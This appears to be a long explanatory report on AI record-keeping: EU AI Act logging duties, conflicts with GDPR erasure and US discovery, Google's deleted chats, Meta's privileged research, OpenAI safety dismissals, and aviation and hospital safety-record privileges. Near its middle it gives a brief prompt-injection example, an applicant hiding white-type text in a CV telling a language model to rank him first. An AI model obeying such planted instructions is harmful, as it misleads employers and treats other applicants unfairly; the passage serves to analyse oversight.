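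The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk AI system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, requires the provider, the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, to keep these logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each must keep only the logs it controls. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless EU or national law, "in particular" data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

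Most chatbot conversations fall outside these rules. ChatGPT and Claude are not high-risk systems when people use them for general purposes, so Article 12 would not have required a log of Adam Raine's or Bradley Heppner's chats, even in Europe. A private user is not a deployer either, because the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* excludes personal, non-professional use. The plumbing firm's agent isn't covered because Annex III doesn't list paying invoices. The list mostly covers uses that risk unfair decisions about people, which is a different risk from an agent sending money to a thief.

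A general chatbot can still become a high-risk system if a company gives it a high-risk job. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that under Article 25 a company that changes a system's purpose like this takes on the provider's duties. An employer whose staff paste CVs into ChatGPT and ask for a ranking could therefore have to keep logs without realising it. The Act's rule for ordinary chatbots is lighter and involves no logging. According to the law firm Cooley, since 2 August 2026 people must be told when they are dealing with one.

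### What counts as an event

Article 12 requires the log to capture events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. It doesn't define "event". The Act sets minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

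For every other use in Annex III, Mahale found no minimum. A technical standard could fill this gap, because a company that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply. But in its 32-word request for a logging standard, the Commission told the drafters only to cover the elements of Article 12. The public can't read the draft, prEN 18229-1, which was open for comment until 20 August 2026.

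Engineers have had to work out for themselves what the logs should contain. In its guide *Record-Keeping*, the appliedAI Institute recommends logging every inference, meaning each time the model produces an output, and matches this log to all three purposes. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for finding gaps in a company's compliance, goes further than Article 12 by calling six fields mandatory: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. Because it asks for only a reference to the input, a hiring log could hold a CV's file number without any of its text.

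The wording of the Act therefore doesn't require companies to log full conversations, but some researchers think a log of system events records too little. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confused roles, careless delegation or weak supervision, and that companies should also record how people and the system worked together. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) relies on Article 14, which requires effective human oversight, and argues that a log can satisfy Article 12 and still be useless for judging whether anyone could have exercised that oversight.

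The argument from Article 14 is stronger because it rests on a duty that the Act contains, but it doesn't justify storing conversations. If a log shows only that a recruiter approved a rejection at 09:14, nobody can tell whether she looked at the application. A record that she had the CV open for 40 seconds would help more than the applicant's whole chat with the tool. But it would also put the recruiter under surveillance, an example of the harm that *Accountability Capture* (2025) warns record-keeping can do.

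Mahale's experiment gives another reason to doubt that a longer log is better. It used an artificial chain of four steps whose true causes were known. A retrieval step was decisive, a later tool call acted on it, and the other two steps had no effect. One way to find the cause of an outcome is to change a single step, rerun all the later steps with new random numbers, and measure how much the result changes. By this measure, one of the steps with no effect scored the same as the decisive one on every run. Replaying the later steps with their original random numbers gave the steps with no effect a score of zero, although the decisive step also scored zero on about one run in ten. An investigator can do such a replay only if the log contains the random numbers. The Act doesn't require logs to include them, and recording them discloses nothing about the applicant.

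### When the duties begin

The logging rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "digital omnibus" on AI published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reason given in its recitals is the late arrival of standards and national authorities.

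A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the required log. Its supplier might lose the exemption by switching to a newer language model, if courts consider that a significant design change.

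Since August 2026, a person affected by certain high-risk decisions has had a right to an explanation from the deployer, and a provider has had to investigate the causes of a serious incident. Mahale points out that the delay leaves sixteen months in which nobody has to keep the logs that either task might need. A company could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, because the omnibus also postponed the classification rules. Even after 2027, providers will have to keep logs for at least six months, compared with ten years for a system's technical documentation.

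The omnibus also created something close to a European preservation order. The Commission's AI Office can require a company to retain all data the Office considers necessary for assessing compliance with the Act, and it doesn't need a lawsuit to do so. This power covers systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, so it applies to ChatGPT and Claude even though they are not high-risk. The Office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act, but that restriction doesn't bind anyone else. An American litigant could still demand the copy the company kept on the Office's orders.

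### What the GDPR requires companies to delete

Three principles in Article 5 of the GDPR restrict how a company can log personal data. Purpose limitation means the company must collect the data for specified purposes and not reuse it in a way incompatible with them. Data minimisation limits the data to what is needed for those purposes, and storage limitation means the company can't keep it in identifiable form for longer than the purposes require. A company that wanted to store every chat in case somebody sued would have to name that purpose, find a legal basis for it and justify how long it kept the chats.

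Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, for example when the company no longer needs the data or has no lawful basis for holding it. The company may still keep what it needs to comply with a duty under EU law or the law of a member state, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. A company facing an American court's order would have to rely on the exception for legal claims, because the order is not a duty under EU or member state law.

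A record of deletions can itself break the rules. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes a 2022 Belgian reprimand to an organisation whose logs contained too much information about erasure requests. According to the paper, organisations tend to store every kind of log because the GDPR lets them use logs to prove compliance.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a judgment from outside the EU that requires a company to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement. The article leaves other lawful grounds for transfer open, so it does not ban companies from obeying American courts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explains in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) that a foreign request is never a legal basis in itself. The company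 needs a legal basis under Article 6 and must also meet the separate conditions for sending data abroad. One permitted ground for a transfer is that it is necessary for a legal claim.

American judges don't consider themselves bound by such limits. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that they may order foreign companies under their jurisdiction to produce evidence under US rules, even if a treaty offers another procedure and a foreign law forbids disclosure. They are supposed to weigh the other country's interests first. Wang's May 2025 preservation order made no exception for European privacy law.

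### European regulators on chatbot data

Italy's privacy regulator has taken the toughest action against a chatbot company. It temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis and for telling people too little about it. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. Earlier in 2024, an EDPB task force on ChatGPT had said that companies must clearly tell users if their chats may be used for training. Neither the Italian regulator nor the task force set a maximum retention period for chats.

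The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) suggest how regulators would approach a log. They concern the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. A platform can cite its DSA duty to protect children as the legal basis for processing data, but it must show that the processing is necessary and proportionate. If the EDPB applied the same test to the AI Act, Article 12 would justify logging only the fields needed for monitoring.

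The guidelines also accept that a platform may sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" to search voluntarily for illegal content. Respondents to the public consultation welcomed this (EDPB, 2026). A chatbot company that scans for threats of violence could make a similar argument. It would have to show that its interest outweighed the users' and that it could not manage with less data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) concern training data, but they suggest ways to use less data that would also suit a log: precise criteria for what to collect, filters that exclude sensitive categories, and codes in place of names.

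EU bodies are preparing guidance on this exact question. In their January 2026 opinion on the omnibus, the EDPB and the EDPS (which supervises the EU's own institutions) said that joint guidelines with the Commission on the AI Act and the GDPR would follow that year. In June the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year.

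### An applicant, an erasure request and an American lawsuit

Suppose a German logistics company advertises for a warehouse planner early in 2028 and screens applicants with an American software company's tool. The software company launched the tool just after the logging rules took effect and runs it through a subsidiary in Munich. Punzi and colleagues divide this kind of screening into five stages. Software extracts facts from each CV, converts them into a list of numbers, scores them against the job description, and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then decides.

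One applicant explains a gap in his employment to the tool's chatbot by mentioning depression. The tool gives him a score of 0.58 and ranks him 41st of 60, and a recruiter rejects him on 10 January. On 12 March he asks the employer to erase everything it holds about him. On 10 May, rejected applicants in California sue the software company for age discrimination, as others did in *Mobley v. Workday*. They demand its logs from every country, arguing that the same model scored everyone.

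| Field | Rule that governs it | After the March request | After the May demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool version, date and time | AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Stays until at least 10 July | Software company can produce it |
| File number of the CV | Same articles | Stays, stored apart from his name | A random code replaces it |
| Score and rank | Same articles | Stay until at least 10 July | Software company can produce them under the code |
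| Recruiter's name and decision | Same articles; the GDPR also protects the recruiter | Stays until at least 10 July | Job title replaces the name |
| List of numbers computed from the CV | AI Act if monitoring needs it, otherwise GDPR | Disputed | Available only if someone kept it |
| Full CV | GDPR, Article 17 | Employer deletes it | Nothing left to produce |
| Chat mentioning depression | GDPR, Articles 9 and 17 | Employer deletes it | Nothing left to produce |
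| Reasoning text of an outside company's language model | GDPR, if that company stored it | Employer may never have had it | Plaintiffs would have to ask that company |

The employer has a month to answer the applicant. German law gave him two months from his rejection to claim compensation for discrimination. He made no claim, so the employer can no longer easily argue that it needs the CV to defend itself. Article 9 restricts the use of health data, which gives his mention of depression extra protection. If he is thinking of suing on some other ground, erasing the data could hurt his case. Article 18 would let him ask the employer to keep the data for his claim and not use it for anything else.

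The American demand goes to the parent company in California, which will probably have to produce whatever it can obtain from Munich. According to the EDPB, Article 48 doesn't cover a request that a parent company receives in its own country. But when the subsidiary sends the log to its parent, it makes an international transfer, which needs both a legal basis and a ground for transfer under the GDPR. If the subsidiary handles the data only on the employer's behalf, it must also follow the employer's instructions. Article 48 would apply if a Californian court ordered the German employer itself to hand over the log. The plaintiffs could then send a request through the German authorities under the Hague Evidence Convention.

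A coded version of the log would meet most of the privacy concerns, but it would be of little use to the plaintiffs. It would contain scores but no ages, so they couldn't test whether the tool marked down older people. They would need the CVs, or at least dates of birth, to do that.

If the software company had no reason to expect the lawsuit in March, deleting the CV was routine and Rule 37(e) would not penalise the loss. If the plaintiffs' lawyers had sent a warning letter in February, the company already had a duty under American law to preserve relevant records when the German request arrived. It could invoke the GDPR's exception for legal claims, which isn't limited to claims in European courts. But it would have to show that a case about Californian applicants made it necessary to keep this man's CV, and a German regulator might well disagree. The company could therefore face a penalty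 under American law for deleting the CV or under the GDPR for keeping it.

Data collected to test for bias would be even harder to obtain. Article 4a, which the omnibus added to the AI Act, lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must not pass the data to other parties, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. An American judge could still order a company to produce the data, but the rule gives companies some assurance that the data they use to look for discrimination won't become evidence against them. Article 12 gives no such assurance for ordinary logs.

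### American retention rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 12, but some industries must keep records before any dispute arises. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep communications relating to their business for three years. The rule would normally cover the replies that a broker's chatbot sends to customers, but it is less clear whether it covers an employee's own questions to a chatbot.

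Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems, including hiring tools, for four years. The rule covers both the data that went into a decision and the result. If the applicant in the example had applied to a Californian company in January 2028, it would have kept his score, and probably his CV, until 2032. California's privacy law also gives people a right to deletion, except for records that another law requires a business to keep.

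The Californian period is eight times as long as the European minimum and exists mainly so that applicants and regulators can prove discrimination. It makes cases like *Mobley* much easier to bring, but it also means that an employer holds the personal details of thousands of rejected applicants for years, very few of whom will ever sue.

### Conflict or a narrow log

Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, finds points of "tension and inconsistency" between the AI Act and the GDPR, since the first is a product safety law and the second protects a fundamental right. The wording of the two laws partly supports this. The GDPR exempts data from erasure when another law requires a company to keep it, while the AI Act's six-month log retention requirement applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. Because each law makes an exception for the other, a company may be unable to tell which prevails.

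A company that breaks the AI Act's logging rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the GDPR's basic principles, the limits are €20 million and 4%. Because the GDPR fines are higher and there is no official list of what a log must contain, a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to err on the side of keeping too little.

On the other reading, the AI Act supplies a purpose and a minimum period for keeping logs, and the GDPR restricts their contents to what that purpose requires. Article 2(7) of the AI Act supports this reading because it says that the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR, apart from a few provisions such as the one on bias testing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) applies the same idea in a checklist for auditors, which includes verifying that a company keeps only the records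 it needs.

This reading is more convincing because it works for nearly every field in the German example. The employer keeps the record of the event and deletes the text. Only the list of numbers computed from the CV is doubtful, since it is personal data but may be needed to reproduce the score. The conflict between American discovery and European erasure is much harder to avoid than any conflict between the two EU laws.

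A narrow log makes oversight harder. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction in white type on his CV, telling the language model to rank him first. The log would show a surprising score of 0.97, but if the employer had already deleted the CV, nobody could find out why. The employer could reasonably keep the full text of such unusual cases longer than the rest if it says so in advance and sets a deletion date. The Commission and the EDPB could make that choice safer by publishing a list of log fields and exceptions for each use in Annex III, as the Act already does for face recognition.

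## Google's deleted chats and the incentive to keep fewer records

The AI Act can require a company to log what its hiring tool did, but no law makes engineers write to one another about their concerns. Much of what a company knows about its products is in chats, research reports and slide decks that employees didn't have to write. Google's internal chats are the best-documented example of legal risk affecting how long a company keeps such material.

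### A default that erased chats overnight

Google's staff used a chat program with a history setting. According to the Justice Department, which sued Google over its search business, the company generally kept "history on" chats for 30 days to 18 months and permanently deleted "history off" chats after 24 hours. History was off by default for many chats, including every conversation between two people, so an employee with a duty to save evidence had to remember to switch it on for each one.

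The default goes back to a 2008 memo by Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel. Walker mentioned "significant legal and regulatory matters" and announced that chats would be "off the record", according to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. A group of states suing Google argues that the legal matters were the reason for the setting. Companies have other reasons to delete casual messages, such as privacy and security, but they don't usually bring up lawsuits in the same memo as a deletion setting.

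Google deleted chats daily for nearly four years while the government was investigating it and other plaintiffs were suing it. The Justice Department says Google stopped only just before the government moved for sanctions in early 2023.

Google also had an initiative called "communicate with care", under which employees added lawyers to messages and marked them as privileged, according to The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024). Judge Amit Mehta, who heard the search case, wrote that Google "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence".

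These habits have different effects inside a company. A message copied to a lawyer still exists, so colleagues can consult it a year later even if a plaintiff can't. A message that is deleted overnight reaches its recipient, but nobody can use it later to trace how a fault began. If the employee phones instead, or says nothing, internal investigators also have nothing to find.

### Three judges and one sanction

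Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, accused Google of monopolising the distribution of Android apps. Judge James Donato held a hearing on the missing chats in January 2023. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google* quotes Google's defence that it had taken reasonable steps and that the rule on lost evidence "does not call for perfection". Google also argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice, because they had a "massive corpus" of emails, contracts and other documents. It said they couldn't explain what the chats would add, although that is hard to do when nobody can read them.

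Donato found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant messages. He chose a permissive adverse inference instruction, which allowed jurors to infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case but did not require them to. In a later order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024), he wrote that the trial had produced "even more troubling evidence". Employees, including the chief executive, had improperly claimed privilege to keep communications secret, and people throughout the company knew to discuss sensitive topics in ways that left no record.

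Mehta dealt with sanctions in the last three pages of a 286-page opinion, as PYMNTS noted. He was "taken aback" by Google's efforts to avoid a paper trail but thought he didn't need to rule on them to decide the case. In the government's advertising technology case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found a "systemic disregard of the evidentiary rules" but declined to impose sanctions "at this juncture", according to IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025). She added that nobody should take this as condoning the lost chats.

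| Case | Who decided it | Sanction for the lost chats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games | Jury | Jurors could assume the chats were unfavourable | Google lost, December 2023 |
| Search | Mehta alone | None | Google lost, August 2024 |
| Advertising technology | Brinkema alone | None in the April 2025 ruling | Google lost on two of three markets |

The sanctions differed for legitimate reasons. A jury instruction is useless in a trial without a jury, and both Mehta and Brinkema had enough other evidence to rule against Google. But the same reasons make sanctions a poor deterrent to deleting messages. A judge has little need to punish the loss of messages when plaintiffs can win without them, and plaintiffs who can't may also struggle to show that the messages mattered.

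Google has denied mishandling evidence, and the dispute has continued since the practice ended. The group of states asked for sanctions in January 2025. Advertisers and publishers made a similar request, which Google opposed that June by pointing to the "mountains" of electronic material it had supplied, according to *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats* (Sawicki, 2025). Since the 2023 change, Google has kept chats it would once have deleted, but employees can still choose to say things in person instead of writing them.

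### Meta's lawyers and research on teenagers

A dispute over Meta's research into whether its products harm young people is closer to the work of an AI company's safety team than the competition cases in which Google's chats became an issue. In September 2025, two former Meta employees told a Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on risks to children. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, a researcher on Meta's virtual reality products, says its in-house lawyers pushed him to change his findings. Meta denies suppressing research.

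A month later, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled on four documents in the District of Columbia's consumer protection suit against Meta. The company had handed the documents over, then demanded them back as privileged. They dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already defending a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. According to her *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, two contained messages in which researchers relayed advice from Meta's lawyers to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers, and the fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content.

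Williams rejected the District's argument that Meta had waived privilege, but she applied the crime-fraud exception. That exception removes privilege when a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in the District, some other misconduct that undermines the legal system. She found only probable cause, and noted in a footnote that she had not decided whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). In July 2026 the District's highest court refused to overturn her orders, saying it would do so only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion (MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026)).

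Two California judges considered the same documents and upheld the privilege. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes Magistrate Judge Peter Kang's reasoning. Kang agreed that a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence is not privileged, but he found that Meta still had the drafts from before and after the advice. Meta had already produced seven versions of one study. Kang ordered it to hand over the drafts it had not produced, so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed.

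The business groups supporting Meta stress that Kang had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams declined to consider. The two courts also applied different legal standards. Kang's solution seems better for an edited report, since the plaintiffs get the facts and the company keeps its legal advice. But it doesn't help with a study that nobody carried out, because there is no earlier draft to produce. The other California judge, Carolyn Kuhl, held that advice on what to research in future and whether to publish it stays privileged as long as nobody destroys or conceals evidence. Under that rule, a lawyer who talks a company out of studying a danger may leave no record that an opponent can obtain.

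### Internal research in the 2026 trials

In March 2026 Meta lost two jury trials within two days. In the first, a New Mexico jury reviewed internal correspondence and reports on child safety, according to LAist. It ordered the company to pay $375 million. A Los Angeles jury then found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she became hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reported that her lawyers had shown jurors Meta documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other executives discussed the company's efforts.

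More than two dozen states took Meta to trial in August, telling a federal jury in Oakland that it had hidden what it knew about social media's harms. Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry. It again tried to use privilege to limit testimony, this time Sattizahn's. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused a general ban on his testimony about the lawyers and said she would consider each communication separately. In her view, a lawyer commenting on ongoing research is giving business advice, which privilege does not protect. She also doubted that virtual reality research was relevant to a case about Instagram and Facebook, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

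The jury never decided these questions because Meta settled with the states. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that the deal ended the trial before Zuckerberg's expected testimony. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the settlement covered 29 states and was worth $17.1 billion.

An executive at another company could see those sums and decide not to hire social scientists. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, raised this possibility for AI companies after the March verdicts. But he also quoted Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, who said the research was so damaging because its findings seemed to contradict how Meta portrayed itself in public. If Boland is right, Meta could have done the research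 and still reduced the damage by publishing the findings or making fewer assurances.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

AI companies also depend on staff who are willing to report unwelcome findings. Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired safety employees Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", while Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests.

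OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said the company told him in person, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI itself did not link the dismissals to METR. Wang said the reason the company gave was that she had accessed an executive's email.

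Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that OpenAI had given Wang the email access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. The three denied leaking to the press.

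Their main concern was the effect on the people who stayed. They wrote that the dismissals and the rumours about them had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and that if people could now be fired for conduct that was normal last month, nobody would know what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. Later that month, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

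None of this shows that litigation silenced anyone. Several states were investigating OpenAI at the time, but neither side has said that lawyers or lawsuits played a part in the dismissals. A company can also have good reasons to punish employees who mishandle confidential material. The chilling effect is so far only a fear, reported by people who had just lost their jobs, though they know their former colleagues well. The case is still relevant to record-keeping because unclear rules can discourage written warnings, just as Alabama's demand for employees' names can.

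### Why a company might write less

The claim that liability leads companies to record less depends on several steps, and some are much better supported than others.

A company has an incentive to keep fewer internal records if its opponents in court can obtain them and use them to win. The Meta trials leave little doubt that opponents can obtain such records, and Boland's account suggests that the contents matter to juries.

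The next premise is that companies know this and change how they write. Google's default and training are good evidence for it, and lawyers openly advise it. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice filed in support of Meta, cites an article for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell* and quotes a manual advising lawyers to tell staff to "stop writing memos or correspondence regarding the dispute". Advice to stop writing makes records worse, but some of the other advice improves them. An engineer who labels a guess as a guess, or describes a fault without calling it negligence, gives her colleagues a more accurate document.

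For the argument to hold, writing less must also benefit the company, and whether it does depends partly on how courts treat records that were never written compared with records that were deleted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company faces a $500 million lawsuit. It has a 60% chance of losing if an engineer's written warning exists and a 40% chance if the warning was never written. If the company deletes the warning and the court finds out, the chance rises to 70%.

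| What happens to the warning | Chance of losing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps it | 60% | $300 million |
| Company deletes it; even chance that the court finds out | 55% | $275 million |
| Company deletes it; three-in-four chance that the court finds out | 62.5% | $312.5 million |
| Engineer never writes it | 40% | $200 million |

A company benefits from deleting records unless the chance that the court finds out is greater than two in three. Heavier sanctions would lower that threshold, but they wouldn't affect the last row, where the company never had a record. Even if the publishers suing OpenAI win the penalties they want over its deleted ChatGPT logs, another company might respond by storing less from the start.

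The table assumes that nobody acts on the warning. If, in half of these cases, the company fixes the fault before it hurts anyone, its expected loss with written warnings falls from $300 million to $150 million, which is better than silence. A company should therefore want its engineers' warnings in writing if it acts on them, though a company that ignores them is safer in court without a written record. The rules on what a company should have known, discussed earlier with safety flags, would also make silence less attractive.

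The last premise is that the missing records would have helped someone prevent harm, and how true this is varies greatly from case to case. Google's lost chats might have helped prove a monopoly, but nothing suggests that they concerned anyone's safety. If lawyers prevent a study of harm to teenagers, the loss is much more serious, because no one inside the company learns what the study would have found either.

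### What discovery has brought to light

Defenders of discovery can reply that the public would know far less about Meta's research on teenagers without lawsuits. Even the advice to remove unfavourable findings became public because Meta had to produce researchers' messages. Liability is also meant to make products less harmful, and the prospect of paying $17.1 billion gives a company a strong reason to do that.

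This is a strong argument for keeping discovery, but it doesn't refute the claim about under-recording. The Meta documents came from employees who still wrote frankly. If their successors learn from the trials, the next plaintiffs may find fewer and blander reports. Once courts have used candid records against companies, they have to give companies a reason to keep producing them.

Stripping lawyers' advice of privilege could also lead companies to keep fewer records. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argue that companies won't speak frankly to lawyers if they can't predict whether a court will protect the conversation. Both groups represent businesses that would benefit from more secrecy, and they offer legal argument rather than measurements. But a lawyer worried about the Washington ruling could easily give her advice by telephone instead of in writing. Kang's approach avoids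 this because it requires the company to produce every draft but not the lawyer's messages.

*Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) measured a related effect on what companies publish. The paper studied US states that, at different times, made one kind of shareholder suit harder to bring. Companies covered by the new laws then disclosed more, including more earnings forecasts. This fits the idea that legal exposure makes companies say less, but forecasts for investors are very different from engineers' messages to colleagues.

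Google's 2023 change could provide a closer test. If fear of lawsuits affects what people write, Google's staff should have sent fewer or shorter messages once they knew their chats would be saved. If the company kept daily counts of messages and words, it could check this without reading the messages.

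## Aviation and hospitals: safety records shielded from lawsuits

If fear of lawsuits makes people write less down, lawmakers can keep some records out of lawsuits. The United States has done this for cockpit recordings, pilots' reports of their own mistakes and hospitals' studies of medical errors. AI developers must now report some serious incidents to governments, but the laws requiring these reports give them much less protection.

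### Cockpit recordings

After a plane crash, the cockpit voice recorder goes to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but doesn't punish anyone. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1114, the NTSB may not publish the audio. It must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant to the accident, at a public hearing or, if there is no hearing, when it releases most of its other factual reports. For example, it would publish a pilot's misreading of the altitude but not his remark about his divorce.

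Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 1154*, a passenger's family can't use discovery to get the cockpit recording or the unpublished parts of its transcript. A judge can make an exception after reviewing the recording privately, but only if the published transcript isn't enough for the family to get a fair trial and the recording is needed for one. The judge must then restrict the recording's use to that case and seal it if it becomes evidence.

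These limits cover only voice and video recorders, not the flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as altitude and speed. The family can therefore get the flight data more easily than the recording of what the crew said.

A separate rule bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The agency's regulations apply the ban only to the report that gives its view of the probable cause, so lawyers can still use its investigators' factual reports. A family that sues must pay its own experts to prove what caused the crash, but investigators can write their conclusions without worrying about a damages trial.

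Some people think even this much secrecy is harmful. In January 2000, the NTSB's chairman criticised a television programme for broadcasting cockpit audio from a 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder* (2000) replied that the tape showed a crew who broke the basic rules of sensible flying and had no idea of their situation, and that keeping such tapes private made flying less safe. But a transcript can also reveal those errors, and the sound mainly adds the crew's tone, which may matter to a jury and is one reason for the fair trial exception.

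### Pilots who report themselves

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports of mistakes that did not end in an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started the programme in April 1975. By August it had agreed that NASA should receive the reports instead of the FAA. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that this would keep the people reporting anonymous and so bring in more information.

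A pilot's report form includes a strip with her name and contact details. NASA can use the strip to contact her with questions, then time-stamps it and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy. NASA also removes anything else that could identify her or the other people in the report. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, and says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

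The pilot also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of her mistake in some other way, perhaps from radar, it can still find that she broke the rules. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the event did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
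- she can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA tells people not to send it reports of crimes or accidents. It forwards any it receives, with the names attached, to the FAA and either the Justice Department (for crimes) or the NTSB (for accidents).

The programme protects pilots from the regulator but does not give them a legal privilege to withhold their reports from injured passengers. Pilots seldom need one, because the system excludes accidents and NASA soon deletes the pilot's name, so it can no longer disclose who filed the report. However, nothing in the FAA's circular would stop a passenger's lawyer from demanding the pilot's own copy.

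### Hospitals' analyses of their errors

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 creates a privilege for "patient safety work product". The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–21* defines this to include reports, analyses and statements that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation and sends to it. Patient safety organisations are outside bodies, public or private, that collect reports from several hospitals, look for patterns and give advice. They must register with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and health insurers can't run them. They lack the NTSB's power to demand evidence, so they depend on what hospitals choose to send.

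Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of a blood thinner. The chart, the bill and the pump's maintenance log are ordinary records, so the patient's lawyer can demand all of them. But the hospital's analysis of why two similar vials were in the same drawer is privileged if the hospital wrote it for a patient safety organisation.

Under 42 U.S.C. § 299b–22, the privilege applies in federal and state courts, in civil and criminal cases, and in disciplinary proceedings. A criminal court can get the analysis if a judge reviews it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The hospital can also release the analysis if every provider identified in it agrees. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material in breach of the Act faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per disclosure.

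Two other provisions would be useful for AI. A hospital may not punish an employee for making a report in good faith. It also normally keeps the privilege when it shares an analysis with a permitted recipient, such as an approved researcher. AI companies have no such assurance when they let outsiders read a sensitive transcript.

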